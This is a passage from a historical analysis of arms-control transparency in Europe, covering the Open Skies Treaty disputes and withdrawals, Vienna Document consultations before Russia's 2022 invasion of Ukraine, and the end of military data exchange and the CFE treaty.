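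Schmidt counts it as good news that the inspections indicated Russia's major manoeuvres outside the conflict area were not directed at other countries. Golts's account is less reassuring. Drawing on a Russian newspaper's study of photographs and videos, he lists tank, infantry and airborne formations that moved towards Ukraine during the exercises, and says that forces gathered there later intervened directly in eastern Ukraine. Inspectors who count tanks on a training ground and compare them with a notice still cannot tell what orders the crews will get the following week.

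The aircraft came later. Brookings lists five Open Skies flights between 13 and 20 March, some within normal quotas and some voluntary.

| Date in 2014 | Observing state | Territory | Type of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Sweden | Ukraine | Voluntary |
| 14 March | United States | Ukraine | Voluntary |
| 19 March | Romania | Ukraine | Quota |
| 20 March | Ukraine | Russia | Voluntary |
| 20 March | United States and Germany | Russia | Quota |

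Russia made a real concession by accepting a Ukrainian flight during a crisis, but Putin had signed the treaty annexing Crimea on 18 March, two days before either flight over Russia. Analysts could also take up to three weeks to assess the images, and the rules did not let a crew fly parallel passes over a place of particular concern. Both sides could trust that the photographs were genuine, but Lüdeking describes continuing disputes over whether they showed reinforcements near the border.

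The cooperation deteriorated in April, when a joint American and Czech flight due on the 14th did not take place. TASS's *US stance on Open Skies Treaty non-constructive* (2014) reports the Russian foreign ministry's claim that the crew asked for a day's delay, failed to arrive and then asked for another. The Washington Free Beacon's *Flying Blind* cites American officials who said Russia had cancelled the flight to limit observation of its troops. After April Russia accepted no more voluntary flights like Ukraine's.

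These measures gave almost no useful warning about Crimea and did not change what Russia did there. They were more useful for the east, where an estimated 40,000 Russian troops stood near the border before the fighting began. The flights gave governments without satellites their own view of that area, and the refusals were some evidence of Russian intentions. On 3 April Russia's foreign minister reportedly said that Putin had ordered one battalion to withdraw from the Rostov region, which Baer called a potential small step. There is no sign that inspections or flights prompted the order, and Russian troops were fighting in eastern Ukraine by August.

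The trade-off between transparency and security soon affected the other combatants too. In late April separatists in Sloviansk seized a German-led inspection team and held it for about a week. Schmidt says the separatists feared that such visits would be used for reconnaissance against them. Ukraine stopped sending regular updates on its forces, and most of the figures it submitted for 2015 were the previous year's. Schmidt suggests several possible reasons, including that current figures would have helped Russia.

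Ukraine kept using the procedures after 2014 and told the OSCE that it had sent 36 notices of concern about unusual Russian activity. On 25 November 2018 Russian forces fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, which separates Crimea from Russia, and captured the vessels and 24 sailors. On 6 December an American Open Skies aircraft flew over Ukraine at Kyiv's request, with Canadian, British, French, German and Romanian observers on board. This was an "extraordinary flight", one outside the treaty's quotas, and the Pentagon said its timing was meant to reaffirm the American commitment to Ukraine.

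A flight over Ukraine could reveal little about forces inside Russia, and this one came too late to warn anyone about Kerch. It served mostly as a show of support. Russia held the sailors until a prisoner exchange the following September. By then Washington was considering whether to stay in the treaty, and *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that a unilateral American move might leave Ukraine "dangerously unsighted" when Russia next massed its troops.

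## Why the United States and Russia left Open Skies, 2014–2021

The United States justified leaving the Open Skies Treaty mainly by accusing Russia of closing parts of its territory to foreign aircraft. Russia replied that it was applying the treaty's rules or protecting air traffic, and that the United States restricted flights too. For years the parties argued about this in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna that decides by consensus, and the flights mostly continued. In its public reports on arms control compliance from 2005 to 2017, the State Department expressed serious concerns about Russia but did not formally find it in violation. It did so in April 2018, in the report that Davis identifies as the first drafted entirely under President Donald Trump.

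### The 500-kilometre limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a Russian region on the Baltic Sea, cut off from the rest of the country by Poland and Lithuania. It has a naval port, early-warning radars and Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads, so its neighbours especially wanted to observe it. In April 2014 a Polish mission flew 1,500 kilometres over the region. Russia complained that the flight had interfered with civilian air traffic, and on 10 June it told the other parties that no mission could fly more than 500 kilometres there.

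The American legal case was strong. Missions to Kaliningrad usually started from Kubinka, near Moscow, and the parties had agreed that flights from there could cover up to 5,500 kilometres. The U.S. State Department argued in its 2020 report that no clause let a host set a smaller limit for one region within that total, and that an earlier commission decision barred hosts from shortening the agreed distances. Other states kept to the Russian limit under protest.

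Russia argued that the limit did little harm. In May 2019 its delegation told the commission that one 500-kilometre flight could photograph up to 98% of the region and reach any point in it. The second claim is true. Even the Heritage Foundation (2020), which sided with Washington on compliance, acknowledges that the limit did not stop a crew from flying over any particular place.

The 98% figure is harder to believe. Kaliningrad covers 15,125 square kilometres, so an aircraft flying 500 kilometres would have to photograph a strip about 30 kilometres wide (15,125 ÷ 500 = 30.25) without gaps or overlaps. Spitzer gives the strip widths for various Open Skies cameras, and all are narrower than that.

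| Camera and height | Width of strip | Most of Kaliningrad that 500 km could cover |
|---|---|---|
| American panoramic film camera at 10,800 m | Up to 23.2 km | 77% |
| Russian digital system at about 6,500 m | About 12.4 km | 41% |
| American film camera at about 2,000 m | About 3 km | 10% |

A panoramic camera can also see farther to the side in less detail, which may be how Russia reached its figure. Spitzer thinks a single flight could cover the whole region only in rare conditions, with a panoramic camera at an altitude of 10 kilometres and almost no cloud. The Baltic is often cloudy, and a crew forced to fly low would have seen about a tenth of the region. The United States said full coverage required flying about twice the distance Russia allowed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. That implies a strip 15 kilometres wide, which the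 best American camera could photograph in clear weather.

However, Spitzer expects that in good weather a 500-kilometre flight could still have photographed most of the military sites in Kaliningrad whose locations were already known. Observers mainly lost the chance to find something they were not looking for, and that loss would most benefit a state with a secret to keep.

Russia also said that American limits left Alaska much less visible than Kaliningrad. The distances and areas involved support this claim. The original treaty text, published by the Government of Canada (1992), allows flights of up to 3,000 kilometres from Elmendorf air base in Alaska, and Alaska is more than a hundred times the size of Kaliningrad. But every party had agreed to the Elmendorf limit, while Russia imposed the Kaliningrad limit on its own.

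In February 2020 Russia let a joint American, Estonian and Lithuanian mission fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, five more than its limit. The extra distance added almost nothing to what the mission could observe. Sokov reads the exception as a sign that Moscow was ready to relax the limit, while Davis suggests that Moscow may have been trying to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty. The parties never settled the dispute.

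### Georgia, Crimea and the lost season of 2018

The treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota's Human Rights Library, required an observation aircraft to stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any neighbouring state that was not a party. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent countries. Neither had joined the treaty, so Russia said the ten-kilometre rule applied along their borders. In May 2010 it rejected an American and Romanian flight plan on those grounds. All the other parties considered both regions part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty, so in their view Russia had no right to keep observation flights ten kilometres away.

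Russia could not have hidden much there, because, as Spitzer points out, a panoramic camera flown high enough can see well over ten kilometres to the side. The argument was about recognition, since a government that accepted the restriction would have been treating the two regions as states. When Secretary of State Michael Pompeo announced the American withdrawal, he accused Russia of using the ban to "advance false claims that these occupied territories are independent states", the Georgian news site Civil.ge reported.

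Georgia retaliated in April 2012 by refusing all observation flights that included Russians. This was understandable, but the treaty obliged every party to accept flights, and Sokov thinks the Georgian ban could count as a violation as well. When Russia asked in 2017 for a flight over Georgia, Georgia blocked agreement on the next year's quotas. Under the treaty, if talks failed for three weeks, the previous year's allocation for the state concerned would stand. Even so, no regular flights took place among the 34 parties in 2018, and they resolved the deadlock only that October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty Flights Resume in 2019* (2019).

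An American refusal to approve new Russian cameras can't be the main cause of the 2018 delays, though Woolf links the two. The inspection of those cameras ended on 11 September, and the United States signed the approval on 26 September.

In April 2018 Russia offered to resolve the dispute by promising to lift its ten-kilometre restriction, and it did not request a flight over Georgia that year. Georgia kept its own ban, and the suspension of regular flights made Russia's promise hard to test. A mission in April 2019 found the Russian restriction still in place. Sokov believes the parties could have tolerated this indefinitely, as they tolerated Turkish limits on flights over Cyprus.

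In May 2014, Russia invited other treaty parties to fly over Crimea as part of their missions over Russia, and designated a refuelling airfield there. They declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian. As a result, Open Skies crews stopped photographing the naval base at Sevastopol, one of the most important in the region. The dispute was never settled, and changing the flight rules could not have settled it.

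### The refused flight over Tsentr 2019

In September 2019 an American and Canadian crew planned to fly over the Orenburg area while Russian troops were there for Tsentr 2019, a major exercise. Russia agreed to the route but then refused the Orenburg segment, saying heavy military air traffic made it unsafe. It offered to let the crew fly the segment after the exercise there ended. The United States declined the offer, which would have kept the crew beyond the treaty's 96-hour limit.

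Safety was a reasonable concern, but the treaty did not let a host cite dangerous airspace to keep any place out of view. The State Department argued that hosts had to suggest another altitude, route or time during planning, and that Russia made its demand after approving the plan. American officials also said Russia had rejected a compromise route that complied with Russia's own published airspace warning.

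This accusation against Russia was the most serious for the treaty's purpose, because an aircraft that arrives after an exercise can photograph tracks and empty tents but cannot help a neighbour judge what the troops were practising. The United States had complained of refusals during large exercises since 2013. Russia could not have expected to hide Tsentr from American satellites, so the governments that lost most were those without satellites, which could otherwise have bought copies of the photographs.

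### American restrictions

The United States also had limits on flights over its territory. Russian aircraft could not fly over Hawaii until 2007. Washington did not complete arrangements for its other islands, including Guam, which has a major military base, until 2016. Russia made its first flight over Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands in 2019. Sokov notes that American compliance reports nevertheless continued to present the United States' own record as clean.

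In September 2017 Washington announced new restrictions, meant to push Russia back into compliance:

- Russian flights over the Hawaiian islands could cover no more than 900 kilometres.
- American officials would stop waiving certain civil aviation rules for Open Skies flights.
- Russian crews could no longer stay overnight at some refuelling airfields.

Other accounts of the limits include Alaska. *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (Deep Cuts, 2020) mentions limits affecting missile defence sites there, and *Closing the Open Skies* (Wilson Quarterly, 2021) refers to the Aleutian Islands. The State Department called its measures reversible and consistent with the treaty, and Spitzer agrees that they left the whole country open to observation.

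Russia responded the next month. It ended several practical arrangements that had made American flights easier and closed three airfields to overnight stays. Neither side had backed down by the end of 2019. The American measures had made flights more awkward for both countries and had not opened any more Russian territory to observation.

### Cameras and targets

Some American officials objected to the Russian flights even when Russia followed every rule. Their objections became public during a dispute over digital cameras. In 2013 Russia presented a system of forty small cameras built with consumer sensor chips and lenses. The treaty limited its images to 30-centimetre resolution, the same as film, but the United States took eight months to sign the system's certificate because some agencies were suspicious of how much information it could gather.

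This was an odd position for Washington, whose own experts had been urging the parties to go digital since 2005 under the slogan "faster, cheaper, better". A 2016 Brookings report, quoted by the American broadcaster VOA, called the objections "something of a surprise". Any party could buy similar cameras and gain the same advantages beyond sharpness, which were that digital pictures were in colour and analysts could process them by computer. The United States held out again in September 2018, signing the approval for Russia's new Tu-214 aircraft two weeks after the other states present, without giving a reason.

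By 2016 senior officers were warning about the flights themselves. In testimony quoted by Sokov, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the flights gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" about American bases, ports and other important sites. In May 2020 Pompeo went further and alleged that Moscow appeared to be using the pictures to plan precision strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Ports and power stations don't move, so a photograph from a legal flight might help a military planner years later. Sokov points out that Soviet officials made much the same argument when they rejected Eisenhower's proposal in the 1950s.

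Pompeo published no evidence for the charge. When reporters pressed Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford about it, he said he could not go into some of the details and that the practice was "not a violation per se", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. The treaty allowed states to use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, but it included no way to check what an analyst in Moscow did with them.

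Russian planners plausibly used the photographs, since any competent military would keep them, but it is far less clear that they gained much from them. Woolf reports that sceptics of the warning pointed to commercial satellites, which offered sharper pictures than the Russian cameras. The United States also knew where every flight had gone and could study the same images.

The Trump administration also said that the United States could do without the flights because its satellites took better pictures than the treaty aircraft. This is consistent with the targeting argument only because Russia's satellites were much weaker, so the same photographs could be worthless to the United States and still dangerous in Russian hands. According to figures that Sokov takes from Graef, the United States flew over Russia and Belarus 181 times and Russia flew over the United States 77 times. These totals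 do not settle who benefited more, because each Russian flight may have added more to what its government already knew.

### The case for staying

Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote to Senator Deb Fischer on 22 May 2018 that the treaty remained in "the best interests" of the United States. The State Department had formally accused Russia of violations a month earlier. Mattis's main complaint was about the two ageing American Open Skies aircraft, which still used wet film.

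Mattis wanted two new aircraft to match Russia's, and Congress approved $222 million. But since 2014 Congress had regularly attached conditions to spending on the flights and on better sensors, and it later prohibited certification of infrared and radar equipment.

Mattis left office at the start of 2019. In March 2020 his successor, Mark Esper, told Congress that he had halted funding to replace the old Open Skies planes until the administration decided what to do about the treaty. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Congress had provided $41.5 million for that year and that the Air Force had planned to request another $76 million. The old planes were a problem the United States could afford to fix. Pompeo argued that better equipment would only increase distrust, and Senator Tom Cotton, a longtime critic of the treaty, welcomed the saving.

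When Washington sent its allies a questionnaire in early 2020, they said they wanted the United States to stay in the treaty. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that Germany, France, Poland and Britain had told Washington that Russia's violations did not justify leaving. Poland's view deserves particular weight because Poland borders Kaliningrad and had flown the mission that led to the 500-kilometre limit.

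The Pentagon promised to look for ways to give allies more images to fill any gaps. Small states would then again have had to trust whatever pictures Washington chose to share, which was one of the problems Open Skies had solved.

### How Washington left

Reports appeared in October 2019 that Trump intended to withdraw from Open Skies. On 21 May 2020 Pompeo announced that the United States would give the required six months' notice, but said it might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. When a reporter asked Ford what Russia would have to do, he replied that this was "a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it".

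The timing mattered because of the presidential election that November. A law Trump had signed the previous December required his administration to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, but it did not do so. Trump had said when signing the law that such provisions could not override his constitutional powers. If the administration had told Congress on 21 May and waited the 120 days, it could have given notice no earlier than mid-September, and the withdrawal would have taken effect in March 2021, when Joe Biden was president and could have cancelled it. Sokov doubts Trump himself chose the date for this reason, since he expected to win, but thinks some senior officials and members of Congress may have.

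Shortly before the American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator of the treaty, proposed that the other parties pause it at one minute to midnight on 21 November and restart it after Biden took office. Delegates in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea but did not act on it.

Biden had condemned the decision but never promised to reverse it. On 31 March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining would send the "wrong message to Russia" while Russia was still breaking the treaty. On 27 May Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman informed Moscow that the United States would not return. A spokesperson blamed Russia's "failure to take any actions to return to compliance" (Rammer 2021, *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*). The 505-kilometre flight shows that "any" was too strong, but Russia had not lifted either of its main restrictions.

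Rejoining would probably also have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which Biden did not have. By early June the Air Force had sent both of its Open Skies aircraft to a storage yard in Arizona.

### Russia's demand for guarantees

Russia at first stayed in the treaty when the United States decided to leave. In May 2020 its foreign ministry said that the treaty was useful to all its members. Two Russian experts, Yevgeny Buzhinsky and Oleg Shakirov, argued publicly for staying, because only 14% of Russia's flights had gone over the United States and most of the rest over Europe. In October Russia agreed to the quotas for 2021 and reassigned its flights over the United States to European countries.

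Russia's tone had already begun to change in June, when Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that the chance to observe American territory had been the "key condition" for Russia's ratification. In November he demanded written guarantees that the remaining parties would not give the United States data from flights over Russia, or block Russian flights over American bases on their territory.

The first demand had some basis in the treaty, which gave parties the right to copies of the images. The United States was no longer a party from 22 November. Its NATO allies still flew over Russia and shared intelligence with Washington, so Russia feared that the United States would keep receiving the images without having to allow flights over its own territory.

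A new promise would not have solved this problem. Sokov and the Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) observe that the rules already restricted who could have the images. Even with a new promise, a Norwegian or German analyst could have studied a photograph of a Russian base and shared the conclusions with an American colleague without handing over the photograph, and Russia could not have detected it. The Carnegie analysis adds that Washington would have learned little from the images that it had not learned from its satellites.

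In December Russia proposed a rule expressly forbidding transfers of flight data to non-members, and the parties agreed to discuss it on 25 January. On 22 December its foreign ministry sent them a note demanding legally binding acceptance by 1 January. On 30 December, 16 European states, including France and Germany, refused but said they were open to more talks. Others replied separately or not at all.

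On 15 January 2021, five days before Biden's inauguration, Russia announced that it was starting domestic procedures for withdrawal. At the meeting on 25 January, its chief delegate, Konstantin Gavrilov, claimed to have "clear evidence" that Washington had asked allies for signed promises to keep supplying it with images and to refuse flights over American bases. Reif and Bugos (2021), in *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*, report the claim but no documents to support it. The other parties rejected such allegations.

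For the next few months Russian officials said they could still change course if the United States came back. The lower house of parliament approved withdrawal on 19 May and the upper house on 2 June. President Vladimir Putin signed the law on 7 June, and Russia gave formal notice on 18 June and left on 18 December 2021. Both withdrawals were complete before the end of 2021, although some news stories about them have since reappeared online with 2026 dates.

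### Which explanations fit

The United States officially attributed its exit to Russian violations, and the timing gives that explanation some support, since reports of a planned withdrawal appeared within weeks of the refused flight over Tsentr 2019. But the United States had stayed in the treaty for nine years despite the restriction near Georgia and for five despite the one over Kaliningrad. It announced its departure three months after Russia had slightly relaxed the Kaliningrad limit, and Ford would not say what further steps would be enough. The same restrictions applied to more than thirty other parties, several of them much closer to the Russian forces, and none of them followed the United States in leaving.

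The United States benefited less from the treaty than its allies did, which helps explain the difference. It had excellent satellites and most of them had none, so it had less to lose by leaving. But the same was true in 1992, when the Senate heard that the treaty would mainly help allies, and the United States joined anyway. By 2020 the administration gave less weight to helping allies, and it also faced having to pay for new aircraft.

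Open Skies was also the third arms control agreement the United States left under Trump, after the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Sokov traces the same impatience with arms control back to President George W. Bush and finds some of it under Obama. Ford's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), published a month after the Open Skies announcement, reviews 35 years of Russian compliance, which suggests that officials saw the disputes as part of a much longer pattern.

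Biden extended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, within days of taking office but still refused to rejoin Open Skies, so general distrust of arms control does not explain his decision. Without internal records, any ranking of motives is a judgement. Most likely, distrust and low expected benefit led Trump's officials to leave, and the violations gave them a public case that Biden found hard to dismiss.

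The evidence suggests that Russia left because it refused to be watched by the United States, which it could no longer watch. Its officials repeatedly cited the loss of access to American territory, and it sent formal notice three weeks after Biden ruled out rejoining. Sokov thinks Moscow deliberately drew out its domestic procedures, since it had completed similar steps for New START in days. The Carnegie analysis attributes the withdrawal more to status than to security, which fits the small practical value of the guarantees Russia demanded. Russia also gave its partners only ten days over Christmas to sign a legal commitment, which it would hardly have done if it had badly wanted to keep the treaty.

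Some evidence counts against the idea that Russia left mainly to hide its preparations against Ukraine, which it invaded two months after its withdrawal took effect. Russia had started the withdrawal process eleven months before it left, and it had offered to stay if the United States returned, which would have kept foreign cameras over Russian territory. The offer still counts as evidence, though it may have carried little risk because Moscow could see that an American return was unlikely. Russia's departure did end flights over its territory by neighbours that had never stopped accepting Russian flights.

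## The invasion of Ukraine and the end of data exchange, 2021–2026

On 24 February 2022 Russian forces attacked Ukraine from the north, east and south. They had been gathering near the border, on and off, for almost a year. Satellites had photographed them, and other governments had used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities three times to ask what Russia and Belarus were doing. Few states have prepared for war under closer observation, so the invasion is a hard test of whether being observed restrains a state.

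### Three requests for an explanation

Ukraine made the first request on 7 April 2021. In *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3*, the British ambassador, Neil Bush, quoted Russia's reply that it "sees no reason for the implementation of procedures". Thirty-nine states held consultations on 10 April without Russia. Later that month, Ukraine's ambassador told the OSCE that Russia had massed 110,000 troops near the border and in Crimea.

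A Russian delegate did come to the general meeting on 14 April. Courtney Austrian (2021) welcomed this for the United States in *Right of Reply to Russia On Russia’s Military Activities near Ukraine’s border*. But she spent much of her speech rebutting Russian claims that Ukraine was planning an offensive, and she had to ask again for the size, composition and purpose of the Russian force.

Moscow then announced a withdrawal, and in May it let Swiss inspectors into the border regions of Voronezh and Belgorod. According to Davis in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, their report is still available only to OSCE states. Only some of the troops went home, and thousands more arrived in November. Ukraine later told the OSCE that most of the weapons from that September's Zapad 2021 exercise had also stayed. Diplomatic attention may have hastened the spring withdrawal,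 but Russia kept the means to return quickly.

In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and that month it suspended all inspections and evaluation visits on the same grounds. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) quotes the Latvian defence ministry's reply that the pandemic had not stopped Russia from moving troops on a massive scale. The ministry reported that Belarus also cited Covid when it refused an inspection that Latvia requested on 2 February. On 10 February Belarus began a large joint exercise with Russia, called Union Resolve 2022.

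The second request concerned that exercise. On 9 February Lithuania, with Latvia and Estonia, asked Belarus how many troops were taking part, what weapons they had and when the Russians would leave. Belarus answered in writing and came to the meetings. Its *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) to the OSCE listed briefings for military attachés, three press tours and more than 150 accredited journalists. Belarus also invited Lithuania and Latvia to send observers. It insisted that the exercise was below the notification thresholds and that these measures were therefore voluntary, but it gave no totals that the other delegations believed.

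The statements attached to the record of the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022) show why they doubted it. The United States estimated that Russia had roughly 30,000 troops in Belarus. A Belarusian general had announced that almost all of his country's armed forces would take part. Belarus said that some Russian units from the Far East were performing tasks outside the exercise, and described those tasks as border defence.

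This explanation relied on the single-command loophole again, so the American delegation asked who commanded each part of the force. The explanation was also weak because the Vienna Document requires notice when large forces arrive from outside its zone, whether or not they join an exercise.

On 14 February Belarus and Ukraine agreed to let each other's officers observe their exercises. Ten days later Russian columns crossed into Ukraine from Belarus. The invasion came close to what critics of the Helsinki measures had worried about in the 1970s, an attack that began as an exercise with foreign observers present.

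Ukraine sent the third request, to Russia, on 11 February. Accounts differ on whether Russia answered. Davis reports that it missed the 48-hour deadline. The Russian foreign ministry, in Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*, said it had replied, denying any unusual activity and accusing Ukraine of massing troops. According to Suspilne, the Ukrainian public broadcaster, Ukraine's spokesman acknowledged receiving a message but said that it contained none of the requested information and that Russia had marked it as outside the procedure. Russia therefore replied without accepting any duty to do so.

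| Date of request | Asked by | Asked of | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2021 | Ukraine | Russia | Rejected the procedure, skipped the consultations, attended the general meeting |
| 9 February 2022 | Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia | Belarus | Attended, but said the exercise was below the thresholds |
| 11 February 2022 | Ukraine | Russia | Denied unusual activity and skipped both meetings |

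Konstantin Gavrilov, Russia's chief delegate, told TASS on 15 February that the troop movements were regular combat training and needed no notice. Three days later, at the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council and the Forum* (2022), Ukraine put the Russian force at between 126,500 and 150,000 troops, with more than 1,800 tanks. The notification threshold was 9,000 troops, so Gavrilov's position could be correct only if Russia had divided this force into at least 15 separate activities around Ukraine.

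### What each source showed, and when

The Vienna procedure contributed almost no new information about the buildup. The figures that delegates exchanged in Vienna came from national intelligence and from companies that sell satellite images. Open Skies contributed nothing, because Russia's withdrawal had taken effect in December 2021 and timely flights over Russia had been practically impossible since late 2020. Graef attributes this earlier obstacle to strict quarantine rules for foreign crews in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

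| Period | Treaty channels | Commercial satellite images | Published American intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 to January 2022 | Russia refused an inspection, then suspended them all | Armour gathering in western Russia | A plan to attack with up to 175,000 troops |
| 1–15 February 2022 | Russia and Belarus denied that they had anything to notify | Deployments in Belarus near the Ukrainian border | 85 battalion tactical groups near Ukraine; a plan to stage a pretext |
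| 16–18 February 2022 | Other states presented their own figures; Russia was absent | More units arriving despite Russian claims of withdrawal | 169,000–190,000 personnel |

Newspapers were printing commercial images of the buildup by early November 2021. On 3 December the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had found Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. Ukraine sent its February request more than two months after this report made the plan public.

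Commercial images were especially useful for testing Russian statements. In mid-February Moscow announced that some units had finished their exercises and were going home. Canada told the meeting of 18 February that open-source satellite images indicated that more battalion tactical groups, combat units of several hundred soldiers with their own armour and artillery, were still moving towards Ukraine. *Ongoing Violations of International Law and Defiance of OSCE Principles and Commitments* (Carpenter, 2022) counted 85 of these groups on Ukraine's borders on 10 February. Six days later the American figure was more than 100.

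Carpenter, the American ambassador, gave the best-known estimate on 18 February, of between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel, compared with about 100,000 on 30 January. According to N1 (2022), a Bosnian news site, he said this included National Guard and internal security units and the Russian-led forces already fighting in eastern Ukraine, as well as Russian soldiers. Davis later describes all 190,000 as Russian troops massed around Ukraine, which overstates the size of the invading army. As with the Zapad exercises, much of the difference between estimates comes from what people counted.

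Only the published intelligence covered Russia's intentions as well as its forces, and outsiders could not check it. On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners, as an excuse to invade. When a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence, he offered none. A photograph of parked tanks is more persuasive than such a statement, but it doesn't show whether Russia intends to use them.

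Governments that saw the same troops disagreed for this reason. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that the Americans had expected an attack, while French intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. The French were right about the harm, but Russia invaded anyway.

### Why exposure did not stop the attack

Russia meant part of the buildup to be seen because, as with Zapad-81, publicity strengthened the threat. In December 2021 it had demanded that NATO remove its forces from countries that joined after May 1997, and a large army near Ukraine added weight to the demand.

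Russia hid its decision to invade, the part of its plan that inspectors and cameras could not observe. Its diplomats denied for months that it would invade, and many of its soldiers learned they were going to war only hours beforehand. Secrecy of that kind weakens an invading force, because troops who think they are on an exercise don't prepare for a long campaign.

The penalty for exposure was also too small to deter Russia. President Biden had said in December 2021 that he was not considering sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. Moscow faced a threat of sanctions and seems to have expected a quick victory. Darilek's double bind depends on a warned victim being able to ruin the attacker's plan. Ukraine could make the invasion more difficult, but it could not match the force on its borders in the time it had.

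The invasion was still a fair test of military transparency, even though Russia had shut out inspectors just beforehand. Inspectors in Bryansk might have noticed field hospitals, or more ammunition than an exercise needs, but they would mostly have counted vehicles that satellites had already counted. In 2014, inspectors had visited Russia without learning what its troops would do next. Other governments correctly treated the 2022 refusal as a warning. Russia attacked anyway, contrary to the assumption that a government will abandon an attack once others can see it coming.

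Davis concludes that the Vienna Document served as an early-warning mechanism because it drew attention to the buildup, though it could not prevent the attack. Newspapers had already published a lot by then, so the warning was not especially early. Rosa-Hernández's more modest claim, that the document made it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out Russia in public, fits the dates better. Forty-four states attended the February consultations on Ukraine's request, including small countries that could now put questions on the record and receive an official denial, which proved false within days.

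### What the warning changed

The clearest effect was on pretexts. Late on 17 February Ukraine's commander-in-chief warned that the Russian side planned to evacuate civilians from separatist-held towns such as Donetsk and blame Ukrainian aggression. Ukraine's ambassador read the warning to the OSCE the next morning. Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, Feb. 11-18, 2022* (2022) records that separatist leaders announced that same day that they were evacuating civilians to Russia. Metadata showed that they had filmed the announcements two days earlier, before the shelling that supposedly made the evacuation necessary.

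Russia's denials about Crimea caused confusion in 2014, but few Western governments took its cover story seriously in 2022, partly because they had heard it in advance.

Warning also helped Ukraine prepare, though less than it could have. Britain began flying in anti-tank missiles in January. Shortly before the attack, Ukraine moved many aircraft and air-defence units away from their usual bases, so some of the first Russian missiles hit empty positions. But President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly played down the danger because he feared panic, and he called up reservists only in the last days before the invasion.

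Ukraine's army expected the main attack in the east and left the approach to Kyiv from Belarus thinly defended. Yet Ukraine's delegation had told the OSCE on 16 February that 15 Russian battalion tactical groups were in Belarus, mostly stationed along Ukraine's northern border. The government gave this information too little weight, much as other states had disregarded the signs of preparation in Georgia in 2008.

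The effect of early disclosure on allied unity is harder to judge. The published intelligence probably saved time and arguments more than it changed which side any state took. Western governments had weeks to agree on sanctions, and they imposed severe ones within days. On 2 March, 141 states voted in the United Nations General Assembly to condemn the invasion, compared with 100 that had backed Ukraine's territorial integrity after Russia seized Crimea. But many of them would have united against an open assault on a capital city even if they had not been warned.

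### The end of reporting and of the CFE treaty

The annual exchange of military information ended less than a year after the invasion. In July 2022 the Czech Republic stopped carrying out its Vienna Document commitments towards Russia. The next month Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that without trust, verification "becomes a source of intelligence information". In November Ukraine announced that it would not take part in the exchange for 2023.

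On 16 January 2023, a month after the reports were due, Gavrilov sent a letter saying that Russia would not provide one either, according to European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023).

His main argument was sound, because a system in which every member sees everything is hard to maintain once two members are at war. The exchange goes to every participating state, so Russia would have had to give Ukraine a list of its units, weapons and home bases while fighting it. Ukraine had the same reason not to report to Russia.

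Gavrilov's other complaints were weaker. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) reports that he accused 29 states of sending some notifications late and three of failing to invite Russians to their bases. The United States replied that it was still meeting all its commitments, including those to Russia. A Russian foreign ministry official told TASS in March that "we do not renounce our obligations" and that Russia's next steps would depend on what others did. Russia could keep receiving reports from most Western governments without sending its own.

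Rosa-Hernández suggests that Russia may also have been hiding weakness, since its army had lost heavily in Ukraine and was reorganising. Khrushchev refused aerial photography for a similar reason, according to his son. No internal Russian document confirms Rosa-Hernández's suggestion, and the ordinary wartime motive for secrecy is enough to explain the decision.

The CFE treaty ended more formally. President Putin signed a law on 29 May 2023 to withdraw Russia from it, and the withdrawal took effect on 7 November. NATO members suspended their participation the same day, and Belarus followed in May 2024. Little information was lost immediately, because Russia had not sent Western governments CFE data since 2007. But Europe lost its last legal ceiling on heavy weapons while both sides were rearming.

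The weapons that the Soviet Union moved beyond the Urals before it signed the treaty in 1990 had seemed of little use, but Graef observes that Russia has since drawn massively on equipment stored and stationed there to fight in Ukraine. By early 2025, Russia had lost more than 13,000 heavy land weapons of the types that the treaty covered. The negotiators of 1990 had protected NATO against a sudden attack, but stored tanks turned out to matter in a long war. Graef argues that any future limits must take account of reserves outside Europe.

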